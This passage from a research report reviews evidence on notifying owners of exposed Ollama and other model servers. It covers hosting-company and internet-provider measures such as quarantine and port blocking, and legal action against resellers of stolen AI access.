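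Trials with website owners have produced all of the best results, but also some of the worst. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers sent 35,832 reports about flaws in web applications, of which only 2,064 reached their recipients. The campaign had a statistically significant but marginal effect. In 2018, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues looked for the reasons for such weak results in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, which reported a trial on more than 24,000 domains. Still, only 24% of owners with exposed code repositories fixed the problem, as did 17% of those with a WordPress flaw.

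Two German trials had far better results. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, contacted the operators of websites that were leaking information, mostly through a forgotten test page describing the server's software. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, wrote to website owners who used Google Analytics, which records visits to a site, without the privacy setting German authorities require.

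| Trial | Period | Fixed after a notice | Fixed in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |
| Control systems and IPv6, best method | 2 weeks | Up to 18% | About 7% | About 11 points |
| Amplifiers | 2 weeks | No significant difference | | |
| Leaking websites, email | 1 month | 40.0% | 4.3% | 35.7 points |
| Leaking websites, letter | 1 month | 59.0% | 4.3% | 54.7 points |
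| Google Analytics, all messages | 2 months | 56.6% | 9.2% | 47.4 points |

German law requires almost every website to publish its owner's contact details, so the German researchers could write to the person responsible. The researchers in the first three rows wrote to a network's abuse desk. The German owners could also fix the problem easily, by deleting a file or changing one setting. Binding Ollama to 127.0.0.1 is just as easy, but a bare Ollama server doesn't publish its owner's name.

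The newest trial, also German, is reported in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026). The team notified 581 owners of hacked websites between April 2022 and November 2023 and left 205 others as a control group. The hack sent visitors from search engines to fake shops, while anyone who typed in the address saw a normal page. After eight weeks and up to two emails, 42% of the notified sites were clean. Notified owners took about 40 days on average to fix their sites, compared with 52 for the control group. The comparison is not strictly random, because two hosting companies wrote to their own customers and the team kept schools, hospitals and similar sites out of the control group.

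### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that 80% of servers have a contact is reasonable if any contact counts. Li found a complaints address in the public registries for 79.7% of the control systems, 92.4% of the amplifiers and 99.8% of the IPv6 hosts. SentinelLABS warns that complaints procedures work less well when nearly a fifth of the hosts have no clear network type, but those hosts may still have a complaints address.

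The main difficulty is that the hosting company or internet provider behind the IP address has to pass the message on. If half of the networks forward nothing, the 1,656 closures fall to 828. Finding the owner's own contact address is much harder because of the gaps in ownership data described at the start.

How many messages arrive depends on where the addresses come from. In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, 5.8% of the reports got through. When researchers copied addresses from German websites by hand, only 1 to 6% of the messages bounced. The assumed 60% is therefore cautious for carefully collected addresses but far too optimistic for a poor mailing list.

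Owners may not notice an email even when it is delivered. Only two of the emails in Hennig and colleagues' trial bounced. But when the team later phoned owners who had not fixed their sites, 168 answered but declined a full interview, and 75 of them said they were unaware of the email.

*Hey, You Have a Problem* also offers a rough check on the 15-point figure. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the flaw, while 25.5% of all the applications were safe by the end of the month. Since so few reports arrived, the share fixed without one must have been close to 25%, about 15 points lower. Some of that difference probably exists because owners who read such messages are more likely to fix flaws anyway, so the effect of reading one may be smaller.

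The results in the table can't replace the 15 points directly, because most of them count everyone the researchers wrote to, including people who never received the message. Multiplying them by 60% would account for undelivered messages twice. The assumptions give 0.60 × 15 = 9 points per message sent, a little below the 11 points of Li and colleagues' best method.

| Change to the assumptions | Extra servers closed |
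|---|---|
| None | 1,656 |
| 11 points for every message sent | 2,024 |
| Half of the networks forward nothing | 828 |
| Only 5.8% of messages arrive | 160 |
| Owners respond as the amplifiers' operators did | 0 |

The figure of 2,024 is probably too high, because Li and colleagues counted a contact as a success if it fixed at least one machine. Fewer than 60% of the contacts that fixed any machines fixed all of them. An email campaign would more likely lead to a few hundred to about 1,500 closures.

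The result for amplifiers is a worrying precedent. Their operators had much the same incentives as the owner of an idle Ollama server, because their machines kept working and the harm fell on other people.

### What makes a notice work

Writing directly to networks worked better than asking a national response team to pass the message on. Two days after the IPv6 mailing, 9.8% of the networks that received a detailed message had fixed something, compared with 3.1% where the researchers had gone through national teams and 1.4% where they had asked the American team, US-CERT, to inform its foreign counterparts. One of those counterparts told the researchers it had received nothing.

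Response teams do better when they write to owners directly. In Hennig and colleagues' trial, Germany's federal team sent its own emails, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the university and the hosting companies. Whether the intermediary sent the message on apparently mattered much more than whose name was on it.

The sender's name did matter when it implied consequences. In the Google Analytics trial, the most effective message was a letter from a university's law researchers that mentioned fines, after which 76.3% of owners complied. The least effective was an email from computer scientists about visitors' privacy, after which 33.9% complied. A campaign to notify owners of model servers could use the legal argument only where it is true, for instance when a company's server processes customers' personal data. Hennig and colleagues considered a legal warning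 but dropped it because German law gave only vague grounds for one.

Detailed instructions seem to help a little. Networks that received a full explanation by email acted sooner than those that received a short note, although the gap narrowed and was not statistically significant. Only 16.8% of those sent a short note with a link opened the page. Describing what an attacker could do made no difference to emails about leaking websites, and it cut the success rate of letters from 64.3% to 51.9%. Maass and colleagues suggest that some readers took the description for a scare tactic, but they have no firm explanation.

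Letters worked better than emails in both German trials, by 19 points for leaking websites and 11 for Google Analytics. Letters sent abroad may not arrive. In the 2018 trial by Stock and colleagues, 18 of 67 letters came back. Letters would still suit the minority of model servers whose owner has a known postal address. If 10% of the 23,000 hosts had such an owner, and letters worked as well as they did for leaking websites, owners would close about 1,260 servers after 2,300 letters. The 10% is a guess, and the owners of model servers may respond less readily than German website operators.

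The evidence on reminders conflicts. Li and colleagues sent a second message after a month to half of the contacts that had done nothing, and saw no improvement over the other half. In the Google Analytics trial, the share of owners who had fixed the problem rose from 41.2% to 56.6% after a reminder, while the share in the control group barely changed. A complaints desk that ignored the first message or couldn't reach its customer will probably not act on a second, but a busy owner may have forgotten. Sending owners one reminder takes little enough effort to be worthwhile.

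Several teams have offered a website where owners can check whether their fix has worked. Almost half of the owners notified about Google Analytics used one, including two-thirds of those who fixed the problem. But people who use a checking tool have already decided to act, so these figures don't show that the tool caused any fixes. In *Make notifications great again*, researchers gave only some recipients a demonstration tool. According to Maass and colleagues, the tool made no significant difference to how many fixed the problem. A tool may still save the sender time by answering owners' questions.

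In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested a stronger step, quarantine by the internet provider, which the next section covers.

### Faster fixes and extra fixes

The Heartbleed trial cannot show whether notices persuaded owners who would never have acted or hurried those who would have acted later, because the second group received its notice after nine days. That group quickly caught up, and about 57% of both groups had patched something within a couple of weeks. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed and had begun work on it, but many of them had overlooked particular machines or did not control them.

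Notifying owners is still useful even if it only makes them act sooner. If 1,000 owners close their servers 30 days early, intruders lose 30,000 server-days of free computing, even if the number of open servers a month later is the same as it would have been without the notices.

The Google Analytics trial is better evidence of lasting change. Maass and colleagues checked the websites again seven months after the trial ended and found that only 3.5% of those that had complied had lapsed. Of the sites that had not complied by the end of the trial, 24.1% in the notified groups and 14.9% in the control group had since done so. Combining these figures with the earlier results gives roughly 65% compliance among notified owners and 22% in the control group, so most of the notified owners' fixes would not have happened without notification.

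Results without a control group can mislead. An observational report credited notices with an increase of about 50% in the rate at which network operators installed a filter against forged addresses. Researchers at Delft University of Technology then ran a randomised trial with 2,320 operators, and none of their notices produced a significant improvement.

The same caution applies to two campaigns that look very successful. In 2014, Kührer and colleagues worked with response teams and network operators to warn about time servers that attackers were using as amplifiers. There were about 1.6 million vulnerable servers, and the number fell by more than 92% within months. But record-breaking attacks were in the news, and many operators would have acted anyway. When Li and colleagues wrote to amplifiers' operators two years later, the willing ones had probably already acted, which may explain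 why the notices had no effect.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs the Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which looks for internet-connected devices with flaws that ransomware groups exploit. In 2023 it sent 1,754 notices, and the operators of 852 devices (49%) patched them, protected them or took them offline. CISA had no control group, and the notices may not have caused all of these fixes, because some operators patch without being notified. After Heartbleed, more than a quarter of the networks not yet notified patched something within eight days.

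Unlike most senders of notifications, CISA has regional staff who can phone an organisation, and it can legally demand a customer's identity from an internet provider when a vulnerable system relates to critical infrastructure. The legal power does not extend to home computers, so it would not help with many exposed Ollama servers.

### Costs and mistrust

Sending emails costs almost nothing, but finding good addresses and answering the replies take time. For the Google Analytics trial, researchers spent an average of 75 seconds per website collecting contact details, and three people checked every site. The roughly 4,000 first messages and the reminders brought in 946 emails, 41 letters and 56 phone calls. Dealing with these would take about 87 hours at five minutes each. Postage came to around €5,000. In the smaller trial, Maass and colleagues paid about €400 for 500 letters and spent five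 hours printing them and filling envelopes.

Complaints were rare. Nineteen recipients of the Google Analytics messages complained, or about one in 200. Some threatened legal action or tried to bill the researchers for their time, and at least one complained to a university's chancellor. The researchers also received thanks from 260 people. In Li and colleagues' trial, only 4 of the 93 replies written by a person were negative.

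Suspicion is a bigger problem than anger because suspicious owners usually delete the message. Of the 42 owners Hennig and colleagues interviewed, 11 had read the email and taken it for spam. One doubted that a federal office would scan unimportant websites for free. Translating the message can increase suspicion. Messages to German and Dutch networks got less response in the local language than in English, and some recipients said a translated message from an American university looked like fraud.

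Owners have good reason to be suspicious of notices, because, as Li points out, criminals could copy the format of a genuine one and tell the owner to install a malicious "fix". A notice should therefore not ask the owner to install anything, and it should be usable without following a link. For an open Ollama server, it can give the server's address, the scan time and instructions for binding to 127.0.0.1. The owner can confirm the problem by requesting the model list from a phone on mobile data, and can look up the sender's phone number independently. Nine operators of leaking websites phoned Maass and colleagues even though the messages contained no phone number.

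A sender who can't find any contact could leave the warning on the server, for example as a model with an alarming name, but the owner could not tell it from an intruder's work.

### Warnings about model servers

National authorities have warned the public about Ollama, but a public warning reaches only people who happen to see it. China's national vulnerability database lists Ollama's missing login as CNVD-2025-04094 (cited by Hou and colleagues). In March 2025, a Chinese government alert centre also advised users to restrict access to their servers. Twenty months later, Rapid7 still found 1,130 open servers in China. Without a comparable count from before the warning, that count doesn't show whether the warning failed, since owners may have closed many servers while others opened new ones.

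ThaiCERT warned about Bleeding Llama and recommended installing the update and using an authentication proxy. The page's counter shows 746 views, but it is unknown how many of those readers ran an Ollama server.

Germany's response team, CERT-Bund, notifies more directly, routinely sending network operators lists of exposed databases and similar services on their networks. This suits model servers well because the operator needs only an address and a time to identify the customer. But it depends on the operator to pass the warning on, and the notices sent through intermediaries in 2016 seem to have failed at that step.

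Researchers who find flaws in model servers have mostly told the software's maker and then the public, as Cyera did with Bleeding Llama. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of notices to the owners of model servers, or a figure for how many owners closed their servers after receiving one. The estimate of 1,650 is therefore based entirely on evidence from other kinds of system.

### A trial that would settle it

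A suitable trial would start with servers that return their model list without a login in several scans over two weeks. This would remove most short-lived experiments. The researchers would also exclude likely decoys and group the remaining servers by network contact, because one provider may be responsible for hundreds of them. They would then assign whole networks at random to one of four groups:

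- No notice for eight weeks
- An email to the network's complaints address
- The same email from the national response team to the network
- A message that the hosting company or internet provider has agreed to send directly to its customer

For the last group, providers would need to agree to take part before random assignment, and some of their customers would need to stay in the control group. Otherwise, the trial might only show that cooperative providers have more careful customers.

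The main result would be the share of servers that no longer accept requests from strangers after eight weeks. Another check after six months would test whether notification led to extra fixes or only sped up fixes that owners would have made anyway. A server that has only changed its address must not count as closed. Ollama's model list can help identify such servers because it records when each model last changed, to the nanosecond in an example from Hou and colleagues. If the same list of times appears at a new address, it almost certainly belongs to the same server, but if it appears at fifty addresses at once, they are probably decoys. The researchers would have to keep scanning the whole internet on Ollama's port, but would never need to send a prompt.

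The trial would not have to be very large. Suppose 20% of owners close their servers within eight weeks without a notice, and a notice raises this by 9 percentage points, as calculated above. If owners decided independently, about 350 servers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Servers on the same network depend on the same complaints desk, so the trial might need twice as many or more, which is still feasible with some 10,000 open servers.

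The main ethical objection is that the researchers would leave owners in the control group unwarned for eight weeks while knowing their servers are open. The researchers should notify these owners as soon as the eight weeks end, as Li and colleagues did. If a server in either group appears to belong to a hospital or shows signs of a serious break-in, they should warn its owner immediately and remove the server from the trial. Removing such servers only from the control group, as Hennig and colleagues did with schools and hospitals, would make the groups harder to compare.

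## Action by hosting companies and internet providers

An outsider who finds an open model server usually knows only its IP address. The hosting company or internet provider can match that address to a customer, and can restrict access even if the customer never replies to a notice.

| Measure | Who can take it | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a warning | Both | None until the owner acts | Staff time for replies |
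| Closed firewall or safer ready-made image | Hosting company | New servers start out unreachable | Questions from customers who can't connect |
| Closing one port at one address | Both | Strangers lose access through that port | The owner's remote use stops too |
| Suspending the machine | Hosting company | Everything on it goes offline | Lost business for the customer |
| Quarantine | Internet provider | The household loses most of the internet until it responds | Calls, complaints and cancellations |

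### An abuse report at a hosting company

Suppose Germany's response team, CERT-Bund, reports an open Ollama server on a machine rented from Hetzner. The report goes automatically to the abuse contact registered for that range of addresses, according to the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office to which CERT-Bund belongs. Hetzner's *Digital Services Act* sets out what the company does with reports of illegal content:

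1. Hetzner informs the customer, asks for the content's immediate removal and supplies a form for the reply.
2. The customer has until a "reasonable deadline" to describe the fix or explain why the report is wrong.
3. If the deadline passes without a reply, the customer gets an automated reminder.
4. A member of the abuse team checks the content by hand, after which Hetzner may lock the IP address.
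5. The lock stays until the customer removes the content or explains it. The customer can request an unlock at any time.

This procedure is a poor fit for an open model server, which is not illegal content. Hetzner's *Guideline for locked products* (2020) lists common reasons for a lock, including unpaid bills, phishing, spam, and attacks or scans coming from the server, but an open model server doesn't clearly match any of them. If a customer replied that the server was open on purpose, Hetzner would have no obvious ground for locking it. Hetzner also has no access to the software on its customers' servers, so it can't check whether strangers are using the model.

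The BSI asks hosting companies to pass its reports on to customers. SIM-Networks' *Notifications from CERT-Bund* describes another host doing this. A forwarded email may be the only response to an open model server.

Hosting companies differ in how harshly they suspend servers. Hetzner can sometimes let the owner connect to a locked server from one approved IP address, and it lends a remote console for free. At netcup, the owner of a suspended server gets only a rescue system and no help in finding the cause. servinga shuts down the affected service and asks for a detailed statement before restoring it. Some providers block only the reported port at the customer's IP address. This suits a model server best because the owner can still log in to fix it and any website on the same machine keeps running.

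Automatic suspension would also cut off innocent customers. *Advisory* (2026), posted to a mailing list for people who run Tor relays, warns that outsiders can provoke some servers into making connections that look like a network scan. This sets off Hetzner's alarm, and a customer who doesn't respond in time can lose the connection. Hetzner replied that its staff check each case by hand before blocking and that customers are responsible for dealing with the problem. Intruders can also make open Ollama servers contact outside addresses, so an alarm about such a server may be the first sign that someone else is using it. According to Pingoru's *New Dedicated System for Network Abuse Cases* (2026), Hetzner began moving these cases in early 2026 to a new system where customers can see every log file in a case.

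### Ready-made images and firewall defaults

Preventing exposure takes a hosting company less work than dealing with it afterwards. Many offer ready-made installations, called images, that customers can start with a click, and guides for those who prefer to install the software themselves.

Insecurestack accuses Hetzner, Contabo and OVH of promoting self-hosted models without adequate security advice. It found about 7,600 exposed Ollama servers in the EU in April 2026, 3,550 of them in Germany. That concentration fits the accusation, but Germany also has many data centres, so the count can't show that the companies' guides caused the exposure.

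Some hosting companies' setup guides are careless. Kamatera tells customers how to set `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 and open port 11434 in the firewall to every address. A tutorial on Hetzner's site tells people who run the chat website and the model on separate servers to make sure the firewall allows access to the model's port, though a rule admitting only the chat server's address would work just as well. The tutorial from centron is better because it publishes the chat website on 127.0.0.1 only and explains that Docker would otherwise bypass the firewall.

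The images vary as much as the guides:

- **Hostinger's GPU servers** have public addresses and no automatic protection. Hostinger states that securing the applications is the customer's job. Its image for the Ollama chat website makes the first visitor the administrator, so a stranger who arrives before the owner can take it over. The image for InvokeAI, an image generator, has no login at all. The company's template for ordinary rented servers, described by Hostinger (2024), also asks for an account on the first visit.
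- **China Telecom's cloud** comes closest to a safe default. According to CTyun, its image binds Ollama to 127.0.0.1 and the machine opens no ports until the customer adds a rule. vLLM in the same image listens on every network, so the firewall is all that protects it.
- **Elestio**, which manages servers for its customers, puts Ollama behind a proxy and never exposes its port directly, according to Elestio's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Wide Open Right Now*. The article is also an advertisement for the service, which starts at $16 a month.
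- **Huawei Cloud** restricts remote login to approved addresses in its ready-made Ollama installation, as Huawei Cloud's *Getting Started* explains. That protects the administrator's access, which is a separate matter from the model's port.

No hosting company appears to have announced in 2025 or 2026 that it had tightened an existing image or firewall default because of exposed model servers. The safer images may have been that way from the start.

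Getting a host to fix an insecure image can also be difficult. CERT Coordination Center's *VPS.org one-click deployment templates contain multiple vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a database image that accepted connections from every network and had the password "postgres". The center, a US group that coordinates fixes for software flaws, tried to contact the host on 5 June and had still not reached anyone when it published the warning on 31 July.

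### The trial of quarantine on home connections

An internet provider can quarantine a home connection by blocking most of its internet access and redirecting the customer's browser to a page about the problem. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) on customers whose devices had Mirai, malware that infects cameras, video recorders and routers to attack other systems.

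The researchers worked with a European provider that has several million customers and receives a daily list of infected addresses from Shadowserver. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned newly listed customers to quarantine, only an email, or no notice for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and antivirus tools. They could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, ask the staff for help, or wait 30 days. Customers quarantined repeatedly within a month could no longer release themselves.

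The team kept watching for 21 days after the two-week trial period to avoid counting a device as clean when it had only gone quiet. Any customer who reappeared was counted as still infected.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier quarantine with an older message, not randomised | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
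| Customers of a cheaper brand, no notice, not randomised | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice, not randomised | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine did significantly better than no notice, while email made no detectable difference. The groups were small, so by a standard calculation the true advantage of quarantine over no notice could be anywhere from about 3 to 34 percentage points.

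Many devices recovered without a notice partly because Mirai stays in memory and disappears when the device restarts. Restarting doesn't fix the weakness that let it in, though. When the researchers restarted seven infected devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, six were reinfected, on average within an hour. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group were reinfected in the following five months. Some had disconnected the device or reset the router, but most of the customers who received no notice also stayed clean for weeks. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the low reinfection rate.

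The quarantines created more support work for the provider. Of the 137 quarantined customers in the two groups, 65 contacted the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got only an email. About a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which can't remove malware from a camera. Twenty-two said they couldn't work during the quarantine, and six threatened to cancel their contracts.

### What carries over to model servers

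The 74% recovery rate for Mirai infections without a notice is no guide to how many exposed model servers would close without one. Unlike Mirai victims, owners install model servers on purpose and may have opened them on purpose too. Restarting the machine usually doesn't help, because Ollama commonly starts again with the same settings.

*Tell Me You Fixed It*, another quarantine study by Çetin and colleagues, is a closer match. It covered 1,688 home customers of a European provider who were running either an open DNS resolver, which looks up domain names for anyone who asks, or an open mDNS service, which helps devices on a home network find each other. Attackers can use either to amplify traffic aimed at others, so the harm falls mostly on third parties.

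The provider sent its notices between late September and December 2017. In January 2018, 87% of the quarantined customers did not appear in any scan, compared with 75% of those who got only an email and 53% of those who got no notice. Customers were assigned to these groups only roughly at random, because the assignment depended on the day of the week and on how many quarantine places were free. Almost 30% of the customers without a notice had appeared in just one scan, which suggests that their devices were connected only briefly. Excluding these customers would lower the 53% to about a third, so the notices probably had a larger effect than the raw figures show.

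Of 496 notified customers, 80 (16%) did not want to change their settings, for instance because they needed them for online games or to watch a security camera while away. Owners who use their model from a phone or an office would have the same objection, so a notice that tells them to close the port should also explain how to set up a VPN or a login.

When a model server is exposed, the provider can tell the customer exactly which program and port are at fault, whereas with Mirai it could not identify the infected device in its notice. It can also test the port before lifting the quarantine, instead of relying on the customer's word as it had to with Mirai.

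Quarantine is mainly useful for home connections, because customers have to see the quarantine page in a browser and people don't normally browse the web from a rented server. A large share of the hosts in the SentinelLABS survey were on telecom and residential networks. Still, cutting off a whole household for an idle model server seems excessive as a first step. It would be more proportionate for the provider to send an email first and quarantine only the customers who ignore it. In the study of open services, 41 of the 47 customers who received one email and one quarantine notice fixed the problem, compared with 17 of the 25 who received two emails. These groups were small and not randomised, so the result only weakly suggests that escalation works.

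### Blocking port 11434 across a network

A provider could also drop every incoming connection to port 11434 at the edge of its network, without identifying anyone. This would protect owners who don't know that their server is open, the group that warnings most often fail to reach.

Port blocking by internet providers has two well-known precedents. Many providers block outgoing connections to port 25, where mail servers receive mail, so that infected home computers can't send spam directly. Many also block port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing, because computer worms have spread through it.

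Spammers find the mail filter hard to evade because the recipient's mail server listens only on port 25. Ordinary customers lost little, since they can send mail through port 587 after logging in. Blocking port 445 is a closer parallel because it protects the customer's own machine, and most home users never share files over the open internet. The few who do, such as people connecting to Microsoft's Azure file storage, often need a VPN.

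If a provider blocks Ollama's default port, an owner who loses remote access may switch to another, such as 11435, because the port is easy to change. The server would then be just as open and harder to find. Many servers already use other ports. Censys found that most Ollama hosts at Hetzner, Contabo and OVH were on the default port, while most of those at Amazon were not, so a block would achieve more at those three companies than at Amazon. It would not affect vLLM servers, whose usual port, 8000, is used by too many other services to block.

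Filtering port 11434 would probably do modest harm to legitimate users. Owners with an authentication gateway normally use port 443, which would stay open. However, the filter would break safe setups for owners who limit port 11434 to a few approved addresses, and for some people who run the chat website and the model on separate servers. The filter should drop only packets that open a new connection, because home routers sometimes use 11434 as the temporary return port for ordinary browsing. Dropping all packets to that port would occasionally break a web page for no visible reason.

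In the EU, net-neutrality rules in Regulation 2015/2120 limit when an internet provider can block traffic. Customers have the right to provide services from their own connection as well as use other people's. Providers may block traffic to protect the security of the network or of customers' equipment, but only where necessary and for as long as necessary. A provider could easily defend a temporary block during a wave of attacks on a newly discovered flaw, but a permanent block would be harder to defend because the provider could warn the affected customers instead. The regulation covers internet access services, so it constrains a home internet provider much more clearly than a company that rents out servers. In the United States, an appeals court struck down the federal net-neutrality rules in January 2025, though some states have their own.

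A block that customers can switch off in their account would avoid most of these objections. For rented servers, a firewall that closes every incoming port by default is better, because it also covers vLLM and Ollama on unusual ports. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either approach for model servers.

### Why providers tolerate exposed customers

The Mirai trial gives a rough idea of the cost of quarantine. Suppose a provider quarantines 1,000 customers, each help-desk contact costs €10, and a quarter of the customers who threaten to leave do so, each costing the provider €400 a year in revenue.

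- Help-desk contacts: 1,000 × 65/137 × €10 = about €4,700
- Lost revenue: 1,000 × 6/137 × 0.25 × €400 = about €4,400
- Extra customers who fix the problem: 1,000 × (0.92 − 0.74) = 180
- Cost per extra fix: about €50

The prices are assumptions, and the sum excludes the abuse team's wages and the cost of the quarantine system itself. Fifty euros is small compared with the bill from a stolen gateway to paid models, but the provider pays it and somebody else benefits. Çetin and colleagues note that only a fraction of internet providers had a quarantine system.

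Hosting companies have more reason to act on spam than on hijacked model servers, because spam harms their own business. Blocklist operators add the sender's address, other companies then refuse mail from it, and neighbouring customers may also suffer. Hetzner cooperates with several of these operators and warns customers whose addresses they list. A hijacked model server sends text only to the person who requested it, so its address seldom ends up on a blocklist. The hosting company still collects rent, and locking the server would risk losing a customer who has done nothing illegal.

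Current law puts little pressure on hosting companies to act on reports of exposed servers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company can become liable for illegal content or activity if it knows about it and fails to act promptly. A report that a server has no login doesn't show that anything illegal is happening on it. Evidence that someone is using the server to plan attacks would put much more pressure on the host, but outsiders rarely have it.

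Germany goes further for internet providers. The BSI explains that they must inform customers about disruptions coming from the customers' own systems, such as malware infections, whereas hosting companies are only asked to pass warnings on. It also warns that attack victims might claim damages from the owner of a vulnerable server used in the attack. Such a claim would be difficult with a model server because the victim would first have to find out which server the attacker had used.

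Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable before many of them adopt quarantine. Broad liability could lead providers to suspend customers on weak evidence, and the false scan alarms at Hetzner show how that could go wrong. Two narrower duties would carry less risk. Governments could require hosting companies to forward every credible warning to the customer, which many already do automatically for other kinds of abuse. Governments could also require hosting companies to deliver their own model-server images with the ports closed, since a host knows what is in the images it supplies, even though it can't be expected to know what every customer installs.

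## Disruption by courts, police and companies

Restricting one customer's connection doesn't stop the people who sell access to hijacked models. Stopping them usually takes a court order or an arrest, though companies can also cancel the keys, payment accounts and web addresses that the sellers need. Police have used warrants to delete malware from thousands of victims' computers, but an outsider can't close an exposed model server by deleting what is on it.

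### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold access to other people's accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers. Members collected API keys that customers had accidentally made public, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). They set up proxies that forwarded their users' requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. The users generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. teiss reports that Microsoft discovered the scheme in July 2024 and that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

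In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes claims under four federal laws, covering unauthorised access to computers, evasion of technical protections, misuse of trademarks, and racketeering. It also makes two claims under Virginia law, for interference with Microsoft's property and contracts.

Virginia was a useful place to sue because the companies that manage all .net and .org domain names are in Reston, Virginia. A court can order them to hand over a domain even if the site's owner is abroad and never replies. In a separate suit, Microsoft made a typical request that the registry transfer the domain to Microsoft or disable it, and preserve the site's contents as evidence.

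The judge in the Storm-2139 case let Microsoft seize aitism.net, part of the infrastructure behind the scheme. Masada wrote for Microsoft in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help the company find out who ran the operation and how they made money. Microsoft also revoked the group's access and added safeguards.

After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the network began blaming one another. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to inform on fellow members, and one email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

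In February, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names. It dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors. Nobody appears to have announced an arrest or final judgment since, so these remain Microsoft's allegations.

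A judgment might have little effect because all four named defendants appear to live outside the United States. In another Microsoft suit (court papers on Justia), the defendants never appeared, and the clerk entered a default against them in August 2024.

The lawsuit clearly alarmed some of the members. Microsoft describes their reaction as proof of a powerful deterrent, but alarm is weak evidence that they stopped selling. The proxy software was in public code repositories, so anybody with stolen keys could set up a replacement under a new domain. The security expert Bruce Schneier's assessment in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (2025) still seems fair. He called the suit a positive move but was "not sure this will matter in the end".

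The owner of an open Ollama server would struggle to bring a case like Microsoft's. Microsoft had investigators, lawyers and its own records of the theft, while the typical owner doesn't know that a stranger has used the server. US law also generally requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year before a victim can sue over unauthorised access. Electricity for a hijacked home computer costs a few dollars a day, so the owner's losses would seldom reach that sum unless they also paid for an investigation.

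### The resale trade in 2026

silver.inc, the marketplace that Pillar linked to Operation Bizarre Bazaar, was still operating when Cohen and Fogel published their findings on 28 January 2026. Nobody appears to have announced a seizure, arrest or lawsuit against it since. Its hosting company is unlikely to suspend it. Cohen and Fogel describe the host as "bulletproof", meaning that it tolerates criminal customers, and mention thousands of abuse reports.

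A court with authority over the .inc registry could act against the silver.inc domain instead. The plaintiff would also need proof that the shop sells stolen access, which Pillar has not published. An investigator could get that proof by buying access from the shop, sending a distinctive prompt, and asking the AI companies to identify the owner of the key it arrived with.

The shop also relies on PayPal, Discord and Telegram, each of which can close an account without a court order. Research on booters, websites that sell attacks meant to knock other sites offline, provides some evidence that cutting off payments works. After researchers reported booters' accounts to PayPal, the share of the sites that could still take PayPal fell from most to less than a third (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016, *Stress Testing the Booters*). silver.inc also takes cryptocurrency, so losing PayPal would inconvenience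 it but not necessarily close it.

Cancelling stolen keys cuts off a reseller's supply. Google's investigators call services that pool stolen keys and sell access to them "LLM mixers". One of these, Jet Night, offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a victim unknowingly paid for the usage. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Jet Night has admitted on its public channel to having outages. Google thinks the outages happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys.

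Jet Night could not easily pay for the model access it had lost. The nearly $1 million of usage charged to that one victim equals a month's fees from about 16,000 subscribers. The service therefore has to keep finding new stolen keys, which gets harder each time a victim or provider cancels one. This method does not work for an open Ollama server running its own model, because there is no key to cancel.

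The year's larger takedowns targeted services that thieves of AI access could use, but not the resellers of that access. In March, authorities in 14 countries closed LeakBase, where more than 142,000 members traded stolen data, according to ASIS International's *Major Hub of Stolen Data and Large Phishing Operation Neutralized*. Earlier in the year, The CyberWire reported that Google and its partners had disrupted IPIDEA, a network that criminals and state-backed hackers used to route traffic through other people's home connections. No one has published a measurement of either operation's effect on the trade in AI access. Sugue notes that by November, Google was still reporting thefts from companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

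### How long takedowns last

When police close an illegal marketplace, its customers usually move to another, and police have sometimes planned for this. In 2017, the FBI, Europol and other agencies closed AlphaBay, then the largest marketplace on the dark web, and waited while its users moved to Hansa, a rival that Dutch police had secretly been running for weeks. The agencies then closed Hansa too and identified many of its customers (Fortune, 2017). Police could try the same with AI access by taking over one reseller before they close another.

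Forums for stolen data have been more resilient. An FBI official described LeakBase as the third major forum the agency had taken down in four years, after RaidForums and BreachForums. BreachForums opened in 2022 to replace RaidForums, and people revived it more than once after police seized it.

The best measurements again come from booters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared five years of attack counts with the dates of police actions. Attacks fell only briefly after police closed a single site. After the FBI seized 15 sites and made arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. This prevented about as many attacks as stopping all attacks for a little over three weeks.

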